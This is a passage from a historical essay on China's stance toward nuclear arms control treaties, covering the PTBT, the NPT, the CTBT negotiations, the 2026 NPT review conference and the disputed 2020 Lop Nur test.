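The other reasons for a test ban predated American worries about China. India proposed an end to testing in 1954, the year fallout from an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The three powers began their Geneva talks in 1958, when Washington knew little about the Chinese programme and Moscow was still helping it. Countries with no nuclear ambitions also welcomed the PTBT. Iraq, one of the first to sign, told the United Nations that the treaty had helped ease the Cold War, though it regretted that underground tests were not covered.

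After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US and Soviet governments both wanted an agreement that would make another confrontation less likely. Khrushchev opened the Moscow talks by raising the burden of military spending, according to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, and also sought a freeze on military budgets.

These motives make it hard to believe that the treaty was only a device against China. Kennedy's remark of January 1963 is still evidence that he wanted a test ban partly because of China, but he made it to a divided administration in which the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban, and China may have been his best argument for one. He was also speaking about a proposed ban on all tests, which would have hindered China much more than the treaty he got.

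If the treaty's main purpose was to delay China, it failed. China did not join, and its enrichment plant was producing bomb-grade uranium within six months of the signing. The fairest version of the Chinese complaint is that the treaty would have favoured the three leading nuclear powers if China had joined, and that the American president wanted it to favour them.

### Atmospheric tests until 1980

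In June 1966 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said that China would not join the treaty under any circumstances. According to The Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966), the People's Daily was rejecting an American inquiry about a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Washington had linked to the treaty. China had publicly made that promise two years earlier, but the People's Daily called the American approach a trick to draw China into the treaty.

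China carried out its first underground test in September 1969, five years after its first nuclear explosion, but it also continued testing in the atmosphere. About half of its 45 nuclear tests were atmospheric. After a Chinese test in September 1976, American authorities found radioactive iodine in milk in the eastern United States. The last atmospheric test by any country was China's, on 16 October 1980.

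On 21 March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang announced that China would no longer test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Its last atmospheric test had been more than five years earlier, and by then it could test underground, much as the original signatories could in 1963. The pledge brought China into line with the PTBT's main rule without requiring it to sign a treaty it had denounced for two decades. China continued testing underground until shortly before it signed the CTBT in 1996.

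Chinese diplomats have since described the episode more politely. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* details the 1963 disarmament proposals and the 1964 no-first-use promise but leaves out the accusations of fraud and monopoly.

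## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 to 1992

In 1968 China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a fraud, as it had the test ban treaty five years earlier, although the NPT would have recognised China as a nuclear power. The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, but China did not join until 1992.

### The bargain, article by article

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes, has eleven articles. Six of them contain most of what the nuclear-weapon states and the other members owe each other:

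| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not give anyone nuclear weapons, or help a non-nuclear state to get them | – |
| II | – | Must not receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Must export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only under IAEA safeguards | The same, and must accept safeguards on all their own civilian nuclear material |
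| IV | May use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and should share the technology | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same |
| VIII | Can each veto any amendment | Can veto an amendment only while on the IAEA's board |

Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but it bars other kinds of help only to non-nuclear states. The United States can therefore keep helping Britain with its warheads. The United States also interprets the article as allowing American bombs in allied countries, as long as Americans control them.

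Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" and excludes no civilian technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a member can lawfully get close to a weapon. It can then leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

Article VI requires every member to negotiate on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets. Governments have long argued about whether negotiating is enough. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

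### How the IAEA checks

Safeguards consist mainly of bookkeeping and inspections. A non-nuclear member tells the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each site and reports every change. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's records, count and weigh the material, and take samples. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They look for a shortfall big enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The inspectors cannot stop a theft or a diversion, but if a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

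Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the NPT since 1969, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites.

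The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections at home, though all five have offered some facilities for inspection. China signed its safeguards agreement in September 1988, and it took effect a year later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In a 2002 statement that the Acronym Institute reproduces, a Chinese representative said that nine Chinese facilities were under safeguards and that China was the first of the five to bring an Additional Protocol into force.

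### The cut-off date of 1 January 1967

Article IX(3) of the treaty defines the nuclear-weapon states, without naming them, as those that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, so a state could no longer qualify by testing a weapon.

The NPT required only one nuclear explosion before the cut-off, and China had carried out five tests by then, so it qualified as a nuclear-weapon state on the same terms as the United States. Its full-scale hydrogen bomb test of June 1967 came too late to count but wasn't needed. India, which first tested in 1974, can join only by giving up its weapons.

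The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state matched how people already counted the nuclear powers. *Chinese Views on the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (China Quarterly, 1966) called China "the fifth nuclear power" and observed that Beijing took the spread of nuclear weapons to mean their spread beyond the existing five. The Soviet government saw things differently, since China was the new nuclear power that worried it most. But a treaty that classed China as non-nuclear would have required it to disarm before joining, and there was no prospect of that.

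### China's objections

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968. The People's Daily responded the next day with a commentary calling the treaty "a big plot and a big fraud". Peking Review (1968), a Beijing weekly for foreign readers, printed the commentary in English.

The commentary objected partly to the treaty's unequal rights, calling the NPT a "thoroughly unequal treaty". "Unequal treaties" is the Chinese name for the agreements foreign powers forced on the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century. The commentary said the NPT would bind non-nuclear states "hand and foot", taking away their right to develop nuclear weapons in self-defence and even restricting their civilian use of atomic energy. It also cited a Chinese saying that magistrates may burn down houses while ordinary people may not light a lamp.

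This was a fair description of Articles I to III, but the commentary described only an American and Soviet monopoly and did not mention that the treaty would give China the same rights. It also predicted that more countries would get the bomb: the nuclear monopoly "was broken long ago and will certainly be broken again". It did not suggest that this would be bad.

The charge of superpower collusion was also partly right. Quester's *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls the Soviet Union the treaty's co-author with the United States. The People's Daily went further, calling the treaty part of an "anti-China plot" to surround the country by extending a "nuclear umbrella" to India and other neighbours. The treaty's text gives little support to this claim. It put no limit on China's arsenal, and it asked Japan and West Germany, which China and the Soviet Union had reason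 to fear, to renounce the bomb.

The People's Daily also objected that the superpowers gave up nothing. They could keep making and stockpiling weapons and adding bases, and they did not promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. This complaint has held up better than the other two. The treaty still contains no such promise, and the world's nuclear stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

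China kept attacking superpower disarmament through the 1970s. Peking Review (1972) ran a headline about the "Deceitfulness of Soviet 'Disarmament' Proposal", and Peking Review (1976) titled an item on the two superpowers "A Fraud to Cover Up Nuclear Arms Race". But the 1972 issue also printed a statement by the Chinese foreign minister supporting a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. In 1973 China signed a protocol promising to respect that zone, several years before the Soviet Union did. So China could accept a treaty that barred other countries from having the bomb, at least if those countries had proposed it themselves.

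### From the UN seat to accession

In October 1971 the General Assembly transferred China's UN seat from the government in Taipei, which had signed the NPT in China's name, to the government in Beijing. Beijing still did not join the treaty, although it now had a permanent place on the Security Council and could no longer say, as its ambassador had in Warsaw in 1963, that other powers were settling the world's affairs without it.

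The policy changed in the 1980s. China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China neither encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons nor helped other countries to develop them. China and the United States were then negotiating a civilian nuclear trade agreement, which they signed in 1985.

On 10 August 1991 Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided "in principle" to sign the NPT. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, Li said the aim was to promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, but did not explain how China's signature would do that. Chinese legislators approved the decision on 29 December, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991). China acceded on 9 March 1992, while its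 foreign minister was visiting Britain, one of the three governments that hold the treaty's documents. Three days later it delivered papers to the other two, the United States and Russia, according to China aktuell's *Official Activities* (1992).

A Foreign Ministry spokesman had said in August that China would join without conditions. But Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, recalled in an interview for the Wilson Center (2016) that China issued "a statement of reservations" when it joined. He added that many people thought the treaty was discriminatory. Both accounts can be true if the statement recorded China's political disagreements without claiming an exemption from any article.

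China also hesitated to make the treaty permanent. The NPT's first term was 25 years, after which members had to decide how long to extend it. A shorter extension would have given non-nuclear states a chance to demand more disarmament each time it ran out. An American diplomatic report from September 1992, in the National Security Archive, judged that China would be difficult to persuade to support an indefinite extension, because it feared opposing most developing countries. Members nevertheless agreed in May 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely.

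### Why China joined

Several events shortly before Li's announcement could have affected it. France had said earlier in 1991 that it would sign, which would have left China as the only one of the five outside the treaty. China's relations with Western governments had been poor since the Tiananmen killings of June 1989, and Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit since then. Li could have announced the decision at any time, so the announcement was probably a deliberate gift to Kaifu, whose visit marked the full restoration of relations. Hansard (1991) records that the British prime minister, John Major, discussed the treaty with Li in Beijing in September.

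The United States had also been pressing China to sign the treaty. Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, visited Beijing in June 1991, and the Los Angeles Times described China's signature as a major goal of the trip, perhaps the main one. There is less evidence that the Gulf War influenced China's decision. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme made Western governments more anxious about nuclear suppliers, and they already suspected China of helping several developing countries. But Li did not mention Iraq in the remarks the newspaper reported.

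A different explanation is that Chinese officials changed their minds as they learned more about arms control. China took its seat at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, in 1980, and then needed diplomats and weapons scientists who understood the subject. *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, gives an official version of this account, in which China regarded the treaty as a conspiracy in the 1970s but realised in the 1980s that it was essentially good for peace and development. A state broadcaster would prefer a story about learning to one about foreign pressure, but the order of events partly supports it. Before June 1989, China had already joined the IAEA, promised not to spread nuclear weapons and signed a safeguards agreement. The pressures of 1989 to 1991 may explain when China joined the treaty, but not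 why it had been moving towards it for most of a decade.

It also helped that the treaty required little of China. China did not have to give up any warheads, stop making more or open its weapons plants to inspectors, though it did have to control its nuclear exports more carefully, which limited its freedom somewhat. In return it got legal recognition of its bomb and a veto over amendments, and it strengthened a treaty that kept Japan non-nuclear. The China Quarterly article had already noted a "great Chinese fear of military resurgence in Japan" in 1966. China could have joined on much the same terms in 1968, so its long delay suggests that ideology and the quarrel with Moscow mattered as well as its own advantage.

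### What the non-nuclear members received

The NPT's unequal rights drew objections in Britain as well as in China. In 1967 The Spectator's *The New Kellogg* said that the whole purpose of the proposed treaty was to stop other countries from becoming nuclear powers. It also predicted that the existing nuclear powers would keep a monopoly on civilian technology derived from weapons work.

The second prediction was mostly wrong, since Japan, West Germany and South Korea all built large nuclear industries as treaty members without nuclear weapons. Poorer countries have more reason to be disappointed, because under Article IV suppliers are supposed to share technology but do not have to make any particular sale.

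Non-nuclear members benefited mainly from each other's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. This mutual restraint does more for the safety of Japan and South Korea than British disarmament would. It is the best reply to the charge that the treaty is discriminatory, and it explains why almost every country has joined and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It does not justify the five recognized nuclear states in keeping their weapons permanently, and the treaty never gave them the right to.

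The record on Article VI is mixed. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, far fewer than in 1986. But most of the cuts followed from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and it is hard to show that the NPT caused them. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The United States and Russia still hold roughly 90 percent of the world's warheads, according to *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* (Cook, 2026).

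In 2017 frustrated non-nuclear states adopted their own treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for all its members. Zhao and Wang (2017) note in *China and the Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* that China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that did not vote against starting the talks. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that the goal was "fundamentally in line" with China's own. China then boycotted the negotiations along with the other four. Zhao and Wang explain that China could not join because the treaty prohibits possession and allows no reservations. They also argue that China had no need to denounce the ban, because it would not affect China's nuclear policy as long as China stayed out.

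### The 2026 review conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

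That dispute came on top of an older one about disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure partly on the five nuclear-weapon states' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that disappeared or became weaker, including criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

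China had itself asked for some of the language that was cut. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) proposed that nuclear-weapon states promise not to seek permanent possession of nuclear weapons and not to use them first. Neither account identifies which government removed which phrase, so China may have resisted those cuts while welcoming others, such as the removal of criticism of growing arsenals.

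The same paper calls the NPT "the cornerstone" of nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation. It urges countries still outside to join "as non-nuclear-weapon States as soon as possible", the status that the People's Daily called a form of bondage in 1968. China still complains of double standards, but now in how other governments apply the treaty. For example, it objects to Australia's plan to obtain nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. It also cites the right to peaceful nuclear energy to argue against technology denial, and opposes any country using non-proliferation as an excuse for export controls that cut supply chains.

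China wants the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to cut them first. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026) says that further American and Russian cuts would create the conditions for others to take part, and that each nuclear power should decide for itself how much to disclose. When the United States proposed talks among all five nuclear-weapon states, the Chinese delegate, Sun Xiaobo, accused it of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others and said that China had "no interest".

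The argument was easier to make when China's arsenal was small and fairly stable. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) says the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. SIPRI puts the number at 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026), and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Even then China would have far fewer than either the United States or Russia, so its demand that they cut first would still be reasonable. The expansion itself is harder to reconcile with Article VI, which binds every member, including those with smaller arsenals, to pursue an early end to the arms race.

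Zhang argues that China is following an old strategy of fitting the size of its force to whichever country its leaders consider the main adversary. Ashtakala (2026) argues in *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* that China repeats the disarmament demands of developing countries to escape scrutiny of its own programme, and that its appeal to the gap in numbers weakens as the gap closes. Both could be right, since a government can have a defensive reason for building weapons and still want to avoid scrutiny.

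On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, the United States and Russia met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a nuclear dialogue, which many observers had doubted Beijing would accept. According to the Associated Press' *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026), their joint statement said the dialogue would cover "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". That wording does not commit any of the three countries to discuss the size of its own arsenal.

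## The 1996 test ban treaty and computer simulation

In May 1992, two months after joining the NPT, China carried out its largest underground nuclear test. The test broke no promise, since the NPT does not stop the recognised nuclear powers from testing and China never signed the PTBT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere.

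The ban applies to all members equally, so Chinese objections concerned its unequal effects. The United States had carried out more than twenty times as many tests as China and had far better computers, so it could expect to manage its arsenal better than China once testing stopped.

### What a test shows and what can replace it

A modern thermonuclear warhead has two stages. In the first, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts, and the energy released sets off a larger second stage. All this happens within millionths of a second, and a weak first stage can make the whole weapon fail. States test warheads to find out whether a new design works, whether an old one still works, whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion, and how well equipment withstands a nearby blast.

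Several methods can partly replace nuclear testing. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with explosives but use too little of it to sustain a chain reaction. In laser fusion, lasers heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse, reproducing some of the conditions inside a warhead on a very small scale. Scientists combine the results in computer simulations, which divide the weapon into small cells and calculate how pressure, heat and neutrons move between them.

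Past tests matter because scientists cannot calculate all of this from basic physics. They adjust parts of the program until it reproduces the results of some real explosions, then check it against others. A laboratory with few tests has few left for the check. The tests also need to be varied, since a program that fits one type of warhead may be inaccurate for another, or for a warhead whose parts have aged.

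The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and China carried out 45 between 1964 and 1996. A 2014 opinion column in China Daily counts 210 tests by France and 45 by Britain. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025, also published by China Daily, presents China's low total as proof that the country wanted to avoid an arms race.

The totals exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a country with few types of warhead needs less evidence to maintain them. In June 1993 six Americans, most of them physicists or arms control specialists, discussed a test ban in Beijing with about 25 Chinese experts, many of them from the nuclear weapons laboratories. The American record of the meeting is the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, which its editor compiled from notes taken through an interpreter. It reports that one of the Americans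 suggested China had tested so little because it had few types of warhead, and that a senior Chinese scientist agreed.

Another American, the physicist Richard Garwin, described how a laboratory could train weapon designers without testing. Trainees would model an old warhead on a modern computer without knowing how it had performed, then compare their prediction with the archived result. American trainees could practise on about 90 types of weapon and 1,000 tests. China could run the same exercise, but with far fewer weapon types and tests.

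### Stockpile stewardship and supercomputer exports

In mid-1995 the Pentagon wanted the treaty to permit nuclear explosions equivalent to up to 500 tons of TNT. President Bill Clinton decided on 11 August to accept a ban on explosions of any size, but attached six conditions to satisfy the nuclear laboratories, the Pentagon and Congress. One condition was long-term funding for "stockpile stewardship", the American programme for keeping warheads safe and reliable without nuclear tests. Another was that the United States would keep the ability to resume testing. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the negotiations by a researcher who followed them in Geneva, calls Clinton's decision a trade-off that saved the talks.

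The programme cost about $4.5 billion a year in its early years. It paid for subcritical experiments in Nevada, a very large laser at Livermore in California, and X-ray machines that photograph mock warheads as they implode. Its computing branch, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, aimed to reach 100 trillion calculations a second by 2004, the speed planners thought a full three-dimensional simulation of a weapon would need. The initiative's first large machine, ASCI Red, passed one trillion in December 1996, and the initiative reached its target in 2005.

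In the same years the United States limited the computers that China could buy. Under rules that took effect in January 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell China a computer faster than 7 billion operations a second for civilian use, or 2 billion for military use. ASCI Red was more than a hundred times faster than the civilian limit, although the two scales measure slightly different things. From late 1997 companies also had to notify the US government before selling China any computer faster than 2 billion operations a second, which gave officials a chance to object.

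These rules were looser than the ones they replaced, and Clinton relaxed them again in 1999, mainly because ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding the limits. China imported several hundred American computers above the lower limit in the late 1990s. American scientists had designed most of their existing arsenal on slower machines than China could buy in 1996, so the controls did not keep China from doing useful weapons calculations. But Chinese weapons scientists had good reason to notice that the United States was asking China to give up testing while restricting the best substitute for it.

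### What Chinese weapons scientists said in 1993

At the Beijing meeting, the Chinese scientists said that no country should use a test ban to limit others while preserving its own superiority. They pointed out that even after the cuts planned for 2003, the American and Russian arsenals would each be about ten times larger than those of Britain, France or China. A ban alone would freeze that difference. They wanted the United States and Russia to stop testing and reduce their arsenals first, and they considered a no-first-use pledge by all nuclear powers more important than a test ban.

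One participant repeated the saying about magistrates and lamps that the People's Daily had used against the NPT in 1968, this time about American plans to use force against countries seeking nuclear weapons. Another asked whether simulation would let the United States guarantee its weapons without further tests. The American side answered that simulation and archived data would be enough to maintain existing weapons, but that experts disagreed about how much these would help design new ones.

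China also had a practical reason for delay. Its scientists were working on explosives less likely to detonate in a fire or a crash, and wanted a few more tests to finish. Changing the explosive changes how the plutonium core implodes, so designers want to test the new design. China had conducted 38 tests by then and conducted seven more before it stopped.

Weapons scientists have a professional interest in testing, and American weapons scientists made similar arguments to Congress. But the Chinese scientists also said a ban by September 1996 was possible if all nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China signed the treaty without getting that promise.

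### Bargaining in Geneva, 1994 to 1996

China took part in the CTBT negotiations from beginning to end, which it had not done for any earlier treaty of this importance. Its delegation became much more active under Sha Zukang, a confident ambassador with a strong technical team. The table compares China's main demands with the final text.

| Issue | China's demand | The treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Very small explosions | Ban any test that releases nuclear energy | Bans all nuclear explosions, without defining them |
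| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Let nuclear-weapon states conduct them under international monitoring | Bans them, but members may reconsider at a review conference |
| National intelligence | Exclude it as grounds for an inspection | Allows it if it is consistent with international law |
| On-site inspection | Approval by two-thirds of the 51-member Executive Council | Approval by 30 members |
| Entry into force | Ratification by all members of the Conference and all states with nuclear reactors | Ratification by 44 named states |
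| No first use | A commitment in the treaty | None |

China's position on very small explosions came from its fear of a technology gap. Sha's delegation wanted strict definitions so that more advanced countries could not use loopholes to improve their weapons. This suited many non-nuclear states, which also opposed setting a minimum size for banned explosions. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín Bosch, complained that advanced countries tended to ban a weapon or activity once they no longer needed it. Indonesia went further than China and proposed banning simulation and other laboratory tests, but withdrew the idea in early 1996. By the end of March 1996, after the United States, France and Britain had accepted a ban with no minimum size, China dropped its wording about the release of nuclear energy.

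Peaceful nuclear explosions took longer to settle. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using them for excavation and other engineering work, then given them up. Sha argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not abandon a potentially useful technology forever. Most delegations thought at first that China planned to trade away its demand to allow these explosions for something else. They would not accept the demand, because a device used for digging a canal could also be used as a bomb. India made China's position harder by proposing that any state that had already conducted a peaceful explosion should have the same right, which would have included India because of its 1974 test.

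On 6 June 1996 Sha agreed to a temporary ban. Canada then helped China draft a clause under which a review conference could recommend allowing such explosions, but only if every member agreed. A second conference would then have to approve the amendment unanimously. The clause let China back down without admitting defeat, since any one country can block the change.

The arguments over verification were closer to China's security interests. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors that detect underground shocks, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. The United States also wanted members to be able to request inspections based on their own satellites and other intelligence, citing the secret programme that inspectors had missed in Iraq. China replied that the few countries with such intelligence could use it selectively. It also said that false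 American intelligence had already harmed it, a complaint that the 1993 search of the ship Yinhe had made much stronger. Sha accused the United States of acting as a self-appointed "world police".

The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, allowed national intelligence but added words that the negotiators understood to exclude spying. China disliked the result but accepted it. It did better on the number of votes needed to approve an inspection. Ramaker's draft required a simple majority of the council, or 26 votes, but China wanted 34 because it feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it. Sha said China could not sign without that change, then settled for 30 in direct talks with the Americans. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to Ramaker's text of 28 June.

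China, Russia and Britain also insisted that the treaty should not enter into force without India, Pakistan and Israel. The negotiators made its entry into force depend on 44 countries with nuclear reactors or research programmes, including those three and the five recognised nuclear powers. India refused to sign, arguing that a ban without a timetable for disarmament would preserve the nuclear powers' advantage. Chinese scientists had made a similar argument in Beijing three years earlier. India then blocked agreement in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

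Sha was still dissatisfied. According to the Indian research institute CAPSS (2026), he regretted that the text did not commit the nuclear powers to no first use, and he objected to the inspection procedure and the status it gave to national intelligence.

### The last tests and the decision to sign

China continued to test about twice a year during the negotiations. In October 1993 it had promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996", and its diplomats made clear that it did not want one before then. On 15 May 1995, four days after the NPT's members extended it indefinitely, China exploded a device of around 100 kilotons. France resumed testing that September and carried out six explosions, partly to collect data for computer simulations.

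China conducted its last two nuclear tests on 8 June and 29 July 1996. It announced on the day of the second test that it would stop testing, and it signed the treaty on 24 September, right after the United States, which was the first country to sign.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that ordinary calculations of power do not explain very well why China signed the treaty. The treaty limited China's ability to modernise a small and relatively backward arsenal, nobody paid China to join, and the likely penalties for refusing were modest. Johnston thinks Chinese leaders mainly wanted to avoid looking isolated and irresponsible once most countries, including most developing ones, supported the ban.

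An account by Zou Yunhua, a Chinese participant in the talks, partly supports Johnston. In *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report for CISAC, a Stanford research centre, Zou attributes the decision partly to a wish to follow the trend of the modern world. Zou also cites China's need for a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy, and says that China already had an effective force for self-defence. An insider would naturally favour such reasons in a published account, though Zou also admits that China was not entirely satisfied with the treaty's text.

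In *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), a Japan Times columnist suspected instead that China had signed because a technical breakthrough was about to make tests unnecessary. The columnist also mentioned Japan's partial suspension of aid as a possible reason. The timing is consistent with the laboratories having largely finished what they needed to do, but they could have done so without a breakthrough. Arnett, writing for SIPRI, observed that new missiles and other means of delivery had become more important than new warheads, which would also have made a ban easier to accept. Concern for its reputation may explain why China, unlike India, signed the treaty, and the seven extra tests meant that it gave up less by signing.

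### American opposition and China's supercomputers

Many Americans did not see the treaty as a way to lock in an American lead. The British and American defence establishments had both wanted to keep some right to test. In 1999 the directors of the three American weapons laboratories told senators that stewardship was going well but that they could not guarantee it would always replace testing. One of them, Paul Robinson of Sandia, warned that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it observed the ban strictly while others secretly carried out very small tests. On 13 October that year the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority for ratification.

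These opponents feared that the ban would erode an American advantage, while the Chinese scientists feared that it would preserve one. Both could be partly right, because without testing the American lead in warhead design would grow more slowly, but the United States would still have a much larger archive. Johnson considers the probable freeze useful to Washington, but thinks that all five nuclear powers cared more about preventing other countries from becoming nuclear powers.

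China has since overcome much of its disadvantage in computing. Its Tianhe-1A became the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in November 2010, using American processors, and Tianhe-2 took first place in 2013. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, on the grounds that Chinese supercomputer centres were doing nuclear weapons work. The following year China took first place again with Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors.

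China cannot close the gap in test data in the same way while both countries observe the ban. This may limit how far China can depart from warhead designs it tested before 1996, but it has not prevented the recent growth of its arsenal.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. In 2014, a China Daily columnist was convinced that China would ratify if the United States did, and blamed American behaviour for the delay. He also thought the United States had always aimed to secure nuclear superiority. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty now lacks nine of the 44 ratifications required for it to enter into force.

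### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China used "decoupling", exploding a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock that reaches distant instruments. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty it signed.

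The public evidence is inconclusive. The treaty organisation first said that its sensors had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February it added that they had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. Its network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level, so the organisation could not determine their cause.

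NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a small signal from around the Lop Nur test site at the time the United States gave. The pattern could fit an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

Decoupling, which means setting off a test inside a cavity in rock, makes a clear answer harder to reach. A 2012 report by the American National Academies, which Liang cites, estimated that this could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. According to the same report, tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a country improve its warhead designs. The Chinese scientists had made a similar point in 1993, arguing that a ban should not allow tests below one kiloton.

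American officials have not published the intelligence behind the charge. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) notes that neither the State Department's arms control report of April 2025 nor the Pentagon's report on China that December mentioned such a test. A State Department report from June 2020, however, raised concerns about excavation at Lop Nur and about China's frequent blocking of data from monitoring stations on its territory.

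China called the accusation groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The suspicion was understandable, because President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. In an interview that the Chinese foreign ministry published as *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said the treaty organisation's first statement fully demonstrated that the charge was baseless. He overstated what the statement showed, because the organisation's network may miss small explosions and so cannot prove that none took place.

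An on-site inspection might have settled the matter soon after the event, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. Even if it had been in force, the United States would have needed 30 votes on the council, the number Sha negotiated in 1996.

Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that American officials had been raising their doubts in confidential talks with China. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear tests. Scientists will use the results to check and refine the computer models they use to look for such tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

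## Sanctions after 1989 and exclusion from the Wassenaar Arrangement

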